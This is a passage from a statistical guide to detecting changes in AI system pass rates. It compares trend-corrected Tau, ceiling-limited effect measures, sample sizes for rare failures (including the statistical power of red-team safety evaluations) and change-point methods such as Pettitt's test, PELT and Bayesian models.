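In the constructed series, the median slope is −1/7, a fall of one percentage point a week. Subtracting this trend makes the 6 equal pairs rise, because the trend line is lower on the later days. That leaves 52 pairs that fall and 12 that rise, so the corrected Tau is 40/64 = 0.63. For the system that passes one task fewer each day, the line fits perfectly, so subtracting it leaves nothing and the corrected Tau is 0.

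| Measure | Constructed series, with a step | Steady fall, with no step |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.72 | 1 |
| Tau-U, divided by between-phase pairs | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Tau-U, divided by all pairs | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Baseline-corrected Tau | 0.63 | 0 |

Only baseline-corrected Tau clearly separates the two cases. But the steady fall is an ideal case for it because the data follow a straight line with no noise. Real baselines are noisy and often short, and an error in the estimated slope causes larger errors in the projected values the further the analyst extends the line.

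The correction can greatly exaggerate a modest chance difference, as the first eight days of the constructed series show. Nothing changed during those days, but if an analyst treats days 1 to 5 as the baseline and days 6 to 8 as the later phase, Tau for a decline is 0.47. The median slope over the baseline happens to be +1 point a day, so the line predicts 65% for day 8, when the actual figure was 56%. After the correction, all three later days are lower than every baseline day, and Tau rises to its maximum of 1.

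Tarlow's procedure would have avoided this error, because it corrects for a trend only if a preliminary test finds the trend statistically significant, and the rise over the first five days is far from significant. However, *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* objects that the test's power depends on the length of the baseline. With four baseline days, even a metric that rises or falls every day cannot show a significant trend at the 5% level, because 2 of the 24 possible orders do so, and the two-sided p-value is therefore at least 8.3%. The chapter suggests correcting every series instead.

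Both rules cause errors when the baseline is short. Testing for a trend before correcting leaves real trends in the data, while always correcting can introduce false ones. An operator can calculate Tau with and without the correction. If the results differ greatly, as 0.47 and 1 do, the conclusion depends on a slope that the baseline is too short to establish.

Tarlow's version also uses a different last step, a form of Kendall's rank correlation that adjusts for ties. Every day in a phase has the same phase label, so the adjustment counts many ties even when all the outcomes differ. According to *Tau BC*, the measure then cannot exceed about 0.71 when the phases are equally long and no outcomes are equal. For the constructed series, Tarlow's procedure gives 0.55, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Tau, even though the preliminary test leaves the data uncorrected. *Tau BC* recommends dividing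 by mn instead, which restores the range from −1 to 1. The package reports approximate standard errors for this form, but they ignore the uncertainty in the estimated slope.

*Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* recommends NAP or Tau when no trend correction is necessary, and baseline-corrected Tau when a linear correction seems appropriate. It also warns that extending a trend requires a reason to think the trend would have continued. For a pass rate, such a reason might be that users have been bringing steadily harder tasks, which is a much stronger reason than three or four days of decline.

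### Reporting the parts separately

Defenders of Tau-U reply that its coefficients behave predictably once the analyst understands which pairs each one compares. They advise first examining the difference between phases, the trend within the baseline and the trend within the later phase separately. They would correct for baseline trend only when the analyst has reason to expect one and finds evidence of it in the data.

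This advice works well on the two examples. In the constructed series, the between-phase Tau is 0.72, while the rank correlations for a decline are 0.07 within the baseline and 0.04 within the later phase, so each phase is roughly level with a drop between them. For the steady fall, all three are 1, which shows that the decline began before the update. The defence is a convincing argument for reporting the three parts, but it does not justify the combined number, which is 0.48 for one series and 0.39 for the other under the original formula.

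Separate parts still cannot show what would have happened without the update. Chen and Liang address this in the study design by choosing the treatment's starting date at random from a set of possible dates. On any day between the first and last possible dates, the treatment may or may not have started. They divide each outcome on those days by the probability that the day would have the treatment status they observed, then subtract the untreated total from the treated one. For example, if a day has a 75% chance of being treated, they divide its outcome by 0.75 if the treatment has started and by 0.25 if it has not. Averaged over the possible starting dates, the estimate is correct whatever the trend, because it compares treated and untreated outcomes for the same day.

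In a single series the update date is drawn only once, so the estimate can still be far from the truth. A provider with many deployments could draw a date for each and average the results, as long as updating one deployment does not affect the others. A customer with one system and no control over its updates cannot do this, and has to rely on the baseline to judge whether a decline was already under way.

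## Ceilings and floors

Suppose a system's daily pass rate stays between 88% and 92% before an update and between 78% and 82% after it. Every later day is worse than every baseline day, so NAP, the share of before-and-after pairs of days that show a fall, is at its ceiling of 1. If the pass rate instead fell to between 18% and 22%, NAP would still be 1, even though the system would fail about four times as many tasks as in the milder case.

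The metric itself can also reach a ceiling. A system that passes 99% of its tasks can improve by at most one percentage point, and if it drops by one point, it fails twice as often. A different effect measure can recover the information that NAP discards, but when the metric has reached its ceiling, the analyst needs more data or a harder test.

### When the effect measure stops rising

In the constructed series, the pass rate on days 9 to 16 would have to be another 8 points lower, averaging 44%, for all of those days to fall below the worst baseline day. NAP, Tau, PND, PAND and IRD would then be at their maximum, and no further decline could raise them. PEM is already at its maximum after the actual fall of 4.75 points, and Moeyaert and Fingerhut describe its ceiling effect as severe.

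The rank test has the same limit. Only one of the 12,870 possible orderings puts all eight later days below all eight baseline days, so the one-sided p-value is 0.008% whether the average falls to 44% or to 4%. The usual standard errors for NAP are zero when the phases don't overlap, as if the true value were known exactly. Pustejovsky and colleagues say their software avoids this by calculating the standard error as if NAP were slightly below 1, at 0.992 for two phases of eight days. Newcombe's method gives a more sensible 95% interval, from 0.76 to 1, but it is the same for a moderate decline and a collapse.

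*Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* describes a study that trained school staff to praise specific things students did. On the graph, the training clearly worked better in some cases than in others, but NAP was 100% in all of them. The chapter notes that this may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether there was an effect. Likewise, a NAP of 100% may be enough to make an operator investigate an update, but it cannot show which of two bad updates did more damage.

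### When the metric has no room left

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the highest level observed. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. A pass rate that stays at 99% and one that stays at 57% may look equally flat on a graph, but only the second had much room to rise.

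*SimGuide* (2026) shows how saturation hides differences. It reports five comparisons between ways of giving a planning agent information about its user's preferences. The differences were significant in all five with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of these models. With Claude, four of the six methods achieved a perfect score on most tasks, so there was little room for one to beat another. The paper recommends reporting how many tasks are at the maximum alongside the mean score, which takes almost no extra work.

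A pass rate cannot show improvement at its ceiling or deterioration at its floor. Large falls from the ceiling are easy to see because a metric varies little there, but small falls can be hard to see even when they matter a great deal. A system with a 99% chance of passing each of 50 independent tasks a day gets a perfect score on 61% of days. If the chance drops to 98%, it still gets a perfect score on 36% of days. The expected NAP for this doubling of failures is only 0.65, partly because about a third of the pairs are ties.

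### The arithmetic of rare failures

The number of trials needed to detect a change from a pass rate of p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

in each period. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 99% to 98%, n is about 2,300. At 50 tasks a day, this means 46 days before the update and 46 days after it. A one-point fall from 57% would take far more trials, about 38,600, but it would also matter much less, since it would increase failures by only about 2%.

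When failures are rare, the number of trials needed per period to detect a doubling of the failure rate is about 23.5 divided by the original rate. That is 23,500 trials for a rate of 0.1% and 235,000 for 0.01%. In each case, the analyst can expect about 24 failures before the change and 47 after it. Passing trials add very little information, so monitoring requires more trials as the system becomes more reliable.

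Often there are no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a day with no failures on 50 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still almost 6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to safety tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce none, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%, and with 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. The rate could rise tenfold between two versions of a model, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and stay below both bounds. A test of 520 prompts would probably find no harmful output from either version.

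Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result supports a claim that the harm rate has halved. A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence of a fall from 1% to 0.5%, because it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. In that case, a single harmful output would be stronger evidence against the claim than a clean result is for it, since it is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

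Besides adding prompts, evaluators can use a procedure that elicits harmful output more often from risky models than from safe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that succeeds in 90% of attempts with a risky model and 10% with a safe one. A single attempt that produces no harmful output is then nine times as likely with the safe model. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to get equally strong evidence that the rate of harmful output is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the procedure succeeded equally often with both kinds of model, a clean result would not help distinguish them.

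Another approach is to test where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10 million ordinary trials. The researchers changed the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to generate about 100,000 versions of each, and found that failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue.

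Their method samples such inputs more often, then corrects for the oversampling. If it draws an input 20 times as often as ordinary testing would, a failure on that input counts as one twentieth of a failure. In the best case, this reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 156. It also revealed differences that an ordinary test would have missed. On one problem, two models, both more than 99.9% accurate, had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

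In monitoring, an update may move failures to inputs that used to be safe. The method samples those inputs only occasionally and gives each failure found there a large weight, which makes the estimate erratic. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in tests on generated code. When the sampling covered few of a model's actual failure types, the reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear. Ordinary sampling with the same number of labelled outputs also did badly, finding no failures for most of the models tested.

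### Measures that keep the size of a change

Several effect measures continue to change after the phases have separated. They give quite different pictures of the same movement:

| Change in pass rate | Difference in points | Log response ratio, passes | Log response ratio, failures | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | −10 | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.81 |
| 90% to 20% | −70 | −1.50 | 2.08 | −3.58 |
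| 99% to 98% | −1 | −0.01 | 0.69 | −0.70 |
| 56.75% to 52% (constructed series) | −4.75 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.19 |

The *difference in rates* is the easiest to interpret because it converts directly into a number of failures. For a system with a million requests a day, a fall from 90% to 80% means 100,000 more failures a day, and a fall from 99% to 98% means 10,000 more. The drawback is that a one-point fall looks equally small at 99% and at 57%.

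The log response ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of two means, measures proportional change. Unlike a percentage change, it gives a change and its reversal the same size. A fall from 90% to 80% is a decrease of 11.1% and the return to 90% is an increase of 12.5%, but the log response ratio is −0.12 for the fall and 0.12 for the return. For a proportion, however, the result depends on whether the analyst counts passes or failures. A fall in the pass rate from 99% to 98% is a proportional decrease of only about 1%, but it doubles the failure rate. Anyone monitoring a metric near its ceiling should therefore count failures.

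The log response ratio also needs a scale with a true zero and equal steps, which rules out judge scores. It suits incident counts better. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* cites a comparison in which it worked best for counts, ahead of NAP, with little bias and fairly accurate confidence intervals.

If the baseline has no failures, the ratio requires dividing by zero. Pustejovsky and colleagues replace the zero with a small positive value that depends on the amount of data. For a baseline of eight days with 50 tasks each, that value is half a failure in 400 trials, or 0.125%. If 1% of later trials fail, the failure rate appears to have risen eightfold. With 16 failure-free baseline days, the same later rate would look like a sixteenfold rise. The result therefore depends on the length of the baseline, as it does with PND.

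The *odds ratio* avoids the choice between counting passes and counting failures. The odds of passing are p/(1 − p), so a 90% pass rate means odds of 9 to 1 and an 80% pass rate means 4 to 1. The *log odds ratio* is the logarithm of the later odds divided by the baseline odds. It has no upper or lower limit, and counting failures instead of passes only reverses its sign. However, people easily misread it. When the pass rate falls from 99% to 98%, the odds of failing rise by a factor of 2.02, almost the same as the rise in the failure rate. When the pass rate falls from 90% to 20%, the odds of failing rise 36-fold, although the failure rate rises only eightfold. If a phase has a 0% or 100% pass rate, the log odds ratio needs the same kind of substitute value as the log response ratio.

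Two other measures give odd results near a ceiling. The *standardised mean difference* divides the change in the mean by the standard deviation, often that of the baseline. If the system passed every task on every baseline day, the baseline standard deviation is zero and the measure is undefined. If it failed only one task on one day, the standard deviation is tiny and a modest decline produces a very large value. The *percentage of goal obtained* measures how much of the distance to a target the metric has covered. With a target of 100%, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% scores 50%. This makes progress near the ceiling visible, but the measure requires a target.

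Landman and colleagues designed the *Typicality of Level Change* (TLC) index in 2024 to overcome the limitations of NAP and Tau-U. It has no ceiling and reflects how typical the change is. They argue that it agrees better with visual analysis and does not overcorrect for trends. But because TLC combines size and typicality, an operator cannot tell from it how many more requests will fail, so it cannot replace the difference in rates.

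A measure can preserve the size of a change and still estimate it imprecisely. Suppose a system fails 4 of 400 trials before an update and 8 of 400 after it. The observed failure rate has doubled, but even if all the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 6.6, which is consistent with anything from a fall of more than a third to a more than sixfold rise. The log response ratio also assumes a stable level within each phase, and positive autocorrelation makes its interval too narrow.

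### Ceilings hidden inside an average

A pass rate can be in the middle of its scale even when most tasks are at their ceiling or floor. This would be true of the constructed series if only 13 of its 50 tasks varied. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two versions each of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. Each version answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy was between 37% and 48%, but 52% of the questions in the Llama pair and 67% in the Qwen pair were at the floor or ceiling for both versions. Cacioli excluded these questions from the main analysis.

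To find changes in individual questions, Cacioli used the *Reliable Change Index* (RCI), which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Here each question takes the place of a patient. If the old version answers it correctly in a share p<sub>1</sub> of its attempts and the new version in a share p<sub>2</sub>, then

RCI = (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) / S<sub>diff</sub>, where S<sub>diff</sub> = √(SEM<sub>1</sub>² + SEM<sub>2</sub>²).

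SEM, the standard error of measurement for each version, equals SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the shares across questions and r is the reliability, estimated from the agreement between two halves of the ten attempts. An RCI above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, S<sub>diff</sub> was 0.085, so a reliable change in the share had to exceed 0.167, which means at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

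Llama's average rose by 1.6 points, but 34% of the analysable questions improved and 28% deteriorated. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points, with 47% improving and 39% deteriorating. Half of the reliable changes in the Qwen pair changed a question's accuracy by about 90 percentage points or more. The two Llama percentages add up to 62%, but the paper's table gives a total of 45%.

The threshold is also too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. S<sub>diff</sub> is the same for every question, including those that always have the same result and so have no noise. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least two out of ten about half the time by chance alone, and the RCI will classify the question as changed. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies with difficulty, but reports that estimating it separately for different difficulty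 levels found reliable change in even more questions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

A better guide is Cacioli's permutation test, which shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear by chance. In the Llama pair, 321 questions improved and 270 deteriorated, both above the 229 that marked the top 5% of shuffles. In the Qwen pair, where the corresponding limit was 299, 306 questions improved but only 254 deteriorated. Only the Llama pair therefore provides evidence that an update worsened performance on some questions.

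Regression toward the mean explains part of the pattern. Among Llama questions that the old version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. A better result is likely to follow an unusually bad one, and a result of zero cannot get worse. The exclusion rule strengthens this effect because a question that the old version never answered correctly stays in the analysis only if the new version sometimes answers it correctly. Every such question therefore shows an improvement.

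Cacioli argues that regression cannot be the whole explanation because Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested. This is evidence that the updates had a real effect, although the questions in a subject may also have started at different levels of difficulty for the two model families. All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the amount of hidden change could be quite different in larger models. Operators should still break down a rising average by subject, because someone who used Llama mainly for physics could have been worse off after an update that improved its overall score.

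## Locating a change point in a recorded series

NAP and the other effect measures need a known date at which to split the series. A customer whose provider has replaced a model without notice has to find that date in the recorded scores. Offline change-point methods search the complete series for it.

### Trying every split

The simplest method assumes that the metric has a constant level, that this level changes at most once, and that the noise is independent and normally distributed. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, set out the test for a series of n observations:

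1. Split the series after observation τ and calculate the mean of each part.
2. Calculate the scaled difference, C<sub>τ</sub> = √(τ(n − τ)/n) × |mean before − mean after|.
3. Repeat for every τ from 1 to n − 1 and take the largest C<sub>τ</sub>. Its position is the estimated change point.
4. Divide the largest value by the standard deviation of the noise, and declare a change if the result exceeds a threshold.

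The scaling is necessary because the mean of one day is much noisier than the mean of eight. Without it, splits near the ends would often produce large differences by chance. With it, every C<sub>τ</sub> varies by the same amount when nothing has changed. These are some of the 15 possible splits of the constructed series:

| Split after day | Mean before | Mean after | Difference | Scaled difference |
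|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 56.9 | 52.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 56.75 | 52.0 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 4.5 | 7.8 |

The largest value is at the split after day 5, so the method places the change three days too early.

### A threshold that allows for the search

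If the analyst had known the date, they would have tested only the split after day 8. Its scaled difference is 2.97 times the standard deviation within the two parts (3.2 points). Without a change, a value this large would occur about 1% of the time. An analyst who searches for the date has 15 chances to find a large value, so the threshold has to come from the distribution of the *largest* value.

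Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend finding the threshold by simulating many series of the same length without a change, recording the largest test statistic in each, and using the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. For 16 observations and an estimated noise level, this threshold is about 3.35, compared with 2.14 for a single date fixed in advance. In the constructed series, the largest statistic is 3.11, for a change after day 5. Noise alone would produce a maximum at least this large about 8% of the time. The step is therefore significant at the 5% level if the analyst fixed the date in advance, but not if the analyst had to search for it.

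Multiplying the 0.8% chance for one split by 15 gives 11.5%, which is too high because the 15 splits are not independent. Neighbouring splits share almost all their data.

This overlap is weakest near the ends of the series, where moving the split by one day changes the shorter part considerably. False changes therefore cluster near the ends. An analyst who assumes that each phase lasts some minimum time can exclude those splits and use a lower threshold. In the constructed series, requiring at least four days on each side of the split would reduce the 8% to below 5%, enough to declare a change. The analyst has to choose this minimum before seeing the data, and the method then cannot detect a change in the last three days, which may be the change an operator cares about most.

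The same search works for other kinds of change if the analyst replaces the scaled difference with a suitable likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a model with a change fits the data than a model without one. For rare incidents, a model designed for counts can detect a change much more often. In one simulation by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, the average count rose from 0.075 to 0.125 halfway through each series of 1,000 observations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent counts, detected the change in 50% of the series, while the normal test, applied to transformed counts, detected it in 20%. A likelihood ratio can also detect a change in spread that does not affect the average, which NAP can miss entirely.

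### How far to trust the date

The estimate of day 5 depends on the result of a single task. If the system had passed one more task on day 6, scoring 52% instead of 50%, the scaled difference would have been 10.0 after day 8 and 9.4 after day 5, and the method would have correctly placed the change after day 8. An operator who trusted the original estimate would look for an update between days 5 and 6, and might reverse one that was unrelated to the decline.

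Collecting more days of scores makes a change easier to detect but barely improves the estimate of when it happened. According to Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as much data, so a fall of about 2.4 points would need 64 days instead of 16. How accurately the change can be dated depends mainly on its size relative to the noise, because the observations closest to the change contain most of the information about its timing. Another month of scores would leave the operator almost as unsure whether to blame an update on day 6 or one on day 9. Running more tasks each day would reduce the noise and make the date more precise, but only if the operator had started doing so before the change.

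The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it selects a split where the difference happens to be large. In the constructed series, the estimated fall is 5.3 points at the chosen split and 4.75 at the true one. A second bias arises because analysts estimate the size only after detecting a change, and detection is more likely when noise has enlarged the difference. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a change of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 observations. The test detected it about half the time, and the average estimate was 62% too large. With 400 observations, the test nearly always detected the change, and the average estimate was 7.4% too large.

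### Pettitt's rank-based test

In *A Non‐Parametric Approach to the Change‐Point Problem*, Pettitt (1979) proposed a search that uses ranks instead of means and so does not assume normal noise. For each possible split, the analyst pairs every value before it with every value after it and calculates the count used in Tau, which is the number of pairs that fall minus the number that rise. The split with the largest count, ignoring the sign, is the estimated change point.

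Ranks make the count quicker to compute by hand. R Documentation's *pettitt.test* gives the count for a split after day k as U<sub>k</sub> = 2 × (sum of the first k ranks) − k(n + 1), where the lowest value in the whole series has rank 1 and equal values share their average rank. In the constructed series, the first eight ranks sum to 91, so U<sub>8</sub> = 182 − 136 = 46. The count is 45 for a split after day 9 and 42 for a split after day 5.

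Pettitt's test therefore finds the correct date, but only narrowly. It does not establish that a change occurred. If K is the largest count, the approximate p-value given in *Bootstrap Pettitt test for detecting change point in hydroclimatological data* (2024) is

p ≈ 2 exp(−6K² / (n³ + n²)).

For K = 46 and n = 16, this is 0.11. The ordinary rank test for a known date gave about 0.02 for the same split, so here too the search makes the evidence much weaker.

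Pettitt's count favours the middle of the series because more pairs are available there. It can reach 64 after day 8 but only 15 after day 1. According to *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025), this makes the test slightly more powerful for changes near the middle, while versions that scale the count are clearly more powerful for changes elsewhere. A recent change is near the end of the record, so a customer looking for one should use a scaled version. In the constructed series, day 8 still ranks first after scaling, at 2.42 standard deviations, with days 5 and 9 both at 2.38.

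In the documentation for *pett*, another software version of the test, Jassby and Cloern warn that the test reports a change point even when the trend is smooth. For example, the pass rate of the system that passes one task fewer each day never drops suddenly, yet the test places a change after day 8 with a p-value of 0.007. This misleadingly looks like much stronger evidence than the result for the constructed series, which really does contain a step. Jassby and Cloern advise removing any smooth long-term trend before running the test.

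The test returns the last observation before the change, while other programs return the first observation after it. An analyst who confuses the two conventions will look at the wrong day in an update log.

### Several changes and the penalty for adding one

A year of scores may contain several changes. The analyst could divide the series into any number of segments and measure the fit by adding up the squared distances of the observations from their segment means. But this total, the *cost*, almost always falls when the analyst adds a change point, and it reaches zero when every day is its own segment. *Penalised* methods therefore add a fixed charge β for each change and look for the segmentation that minimises

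cost of all segments + β × number of changes.

With no change, the constructed series has a cost of 233.75. The best single change, after day 5, lowers it by 95.6, which is the square of the scaled difference at that split. For one change, the penalty is therefore the threshold of the single-change test in another form. Trying every segmentation shows how the number of changes depends on β:

| Penalty β | Changes found | Position |
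|---|---|---|
| Above 95.6 | 0 | none |
| 24.1 to 95.6 | 1 | after day 5 |
| 20.0 to 24.1 | 3 | after days 5, 6 and 8 |
| Below 20.0 | 4 or more | various |

No penalty gives exactly two changes. When β falls below 24.1, the best segmentation puts the bad score on day 6 in its own segment, which takes two extra change points. The results then include the true date, but also two false ones.

A common choice is β = 2σ² ln n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For long series with independent normal noise, this makes false alarms very rare. For 16 observations, the simple bound behind this result guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 28%.

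The result also depends on how the analyst estimates σ, and two reasonable estimates lead to opposite conclusions about these 16 numbers. If σ is 3.2 points, the spread left after splitting at day 8, the penalty is 57 and the method finds one change. But the analyst has to estimate σ before knowing where to split. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe a common alternative that uses the differences between consecutive days, since a single step affects only one of them. The analyst takes the median distance of these differences from their own median and converts it into a standard deviation. This gives 6.3 points because the baseline swings from one day to the next. The penalty rises to 219, and the method finds no change.

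### Binary segmentation and PELT

*Binary segmentation* is a quick way to search for several changes. It applies the single-change test to the whole series and, if it finds a change, splits the series there and repeats the test on each part. It stops when no part has a change that passes the threshold. This works because the scaled difference still tends to peak at one of the changes when a series has several changes in level.

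However, binary segmentation adds one change at a time and never revises an earlier one. With β = 22, it finds the change after day 5 in the constructed series and then stops, because the best further split lowers the cost by only 20. An exact search with the same penalty finds three changes, because the splits after days 6 and 8 together lower the cost by 48, more than the 44 they add in penalties.

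*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), a fast exact search. PELT works through the series from the beginning, computing F(t), the lowest penalised cost of the first t observations. If the last change before t came after observation s, the total cost is F(s), plus the cost of a single segment from s + 1 to t, plus the penalty β. F(t) is the smallest of these totals over all possible s.

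To save time, PELT discards candidates s for the last change point that can no longer be best. If F(s) plus the cost of the segment from s + 1 to t is at least F(t), then for any later end point, placing the last change point at t is at least as good as placing it at s. Dropping s therefore cannot make the result worse.

According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), the expected running time is proportional to the length of the series under certain conditions, most importantly that the number of changes grows with the length. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the length. The difference doesn't matter in practice for a year of daily scores, but it can for a log of millions of requests.

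PELT is exact only in that it finds the best segmentation for the cost and penalty the analyst has chosen. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) presents a version that compares whole distributions instead of means. This version finds the number and positions of the changes together, but it also requires the analyst to choose a penalty in advance.

To avoid relying on one penalty value, the analyst can run the search over a range of them. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives an efficient way to do this. In the constructed series, the search returns a single change across a fourfold range of penalties and three changes across only a narrow range, which favours the single change. But a stable result can still have the wrong date, since the search places the change after day 5 at every penalty in that fourfold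 range.

### A probability for every date

A single estimated date hides how close the alternatives were. A *Bayesian* model treats the change point as unknown and calculates a probability for each possible date from the data and a *prior*, which describes what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose there is exactly one change in level, all dates are equally likely beforehand, and the priors for the two levels and the noise favour no particular values. The probability of a change after observation τ is then proportional to

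[τ(n − τ)]<sup>−1/2</sup> × SSE<sub>τ</sub><sup>−(n − 2)/2</sup>,

where SSE<sub>τ</sub> is the sum of squared distances from the two means. For the constructed series, this gives:

| Change after day | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 26% | 3% | 10% | 19% | 17% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |

Day 5 is still the most probable single date, but the change is more likely to have come after day 7, 8 or 9, which together have a probability of 46%. To be 90% sure of including the right date, the analyst would have to consider every day from 4 to 12. This range is less convenient to report than "day 5", but it shows much better how uncertain the date is.

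The analyst can also use information from outside the series. If a provider's log shows updates only on the mornings of days 9 and 13, and one of them caused the change, the analyst can rule out all other dates. The probability is then 76% for the day 9 update and 24% for the day 13 update. However, the model assumes that a change occurred. Its probabilities would add up to 100% even if the series were pure noise, so the analyst also needs to compare it with a model that has no change.

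Natesan and Hedges (2017), in *Bayesian Unknown Change-Point Models to Investigate Immediacy in Single Case Designs*, use this kind of model to test whether behaviour changed as soon as a treatment started. Single-case researchers already know when the treatment started, but an immediate change is better evidence that the treatment caused it. They usually compare the last three to five observations of one phase with the first three to five of the next. Natesan and Hedges instead use the whole series and treat the date of the change as unknown. If most of the probability falls at the start of the treatment, this supports an immediate effect.

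An operator who knows the date of an update can do the same. In the constructed series, the true date gets only 19%, so an immediate effect is plausible but far from established.

Natesan Batley, Minka and Hedges (2020), in *Investigating immediacy in multiple-phase-change single-case experimental designs*, extended the approach to designs with several phase changes, such as reversal designs. Natesan Batley and Hedges (2021) used simulations to compare four versions of the model, because a slope and autocorrelation can both look like a trend, and a short series may have too little data to tell them apart.

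### How the methods perform on real series

Simulations can favour methods whose assumptions match the simulated data. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) therefore uses 37 real series on subjects such as oil prices and national output. Five data scientists marked the abrupt changes in each series without seeing its name, dates or values. They also marked a few simulated series with known answers. They did well on most of these, but two of the five missed the change in a series with a repeating cycle. Language-model scores can have daily and weekly cycles, so people may also misread graphs of them.

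The study compared 14 methods, including one called ZERO that never reports a change. It scored them in two ways: by how closely their segments overlap with the annotators' segments, and by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of reported changes that match an annotated one) and *recall* (the share of annotated changes that the method finds). These are some of the average F1 scores for series that track a single quantity:

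| Method | F1, default settings | F1, best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| At most one change | 0.653 | 0.773 |
| ZERO (never reports a change) | 0.645 | 0.645 |

Binary segmentation did best with default settings. Only four methods beat ZERO on F1, none by a statistically significant margin. With the best settings, Bayesian online detection came first on F1. This method updates a probability distribution for the time since the last change as each observation arrives. But the researchers chose the best settings for each series by comparing the results with the annotations, so those scores are upper limits that an analyst without annotations cannot expect to reach.

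ZERO's F1 score comes partly from the scoring rule, which avoids dividing by zero by counting the start of every series as a change that all methods and annotators have found. If a series has one real change, ZERO gets perfect precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. A method that finds the real change but adds two false ones gets 50% precision and perfect recall, for the same F1. The comparison is still a useful warning that many methods produce a lot of false changes at their default settings.

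The rule also accepts any reported change within five observations of an annotated one. For the constructed series, it would count day 5 as correct, along with 10 of the other 14 possible splits. A high F1 therefore does not show that a method can identify which of two updates a few days apart caused a decline.

Two evaluations from 2026 used the same approach on software speed measurements, which resemble AI metrics in that engineers repeat the same tests as a system changes. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on 1,154 series from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB. Binary segmentation again did best with default settings, with 94% precision and 83% recall. Choosing the best settings for each series raised the methods' average F1 from 0.70 to 0.90. The study excluded series with fewer than 50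 measurements, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a record of 16 days.

The annotations are uncertain. All five of Costa and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 618 of the 5,815 distinct changes that at least one of them marked. The researchers define their targets as changes worth investigating, not confirmed faults, so a high score means that a method's detections match the changes experts marked when looking at a graph.

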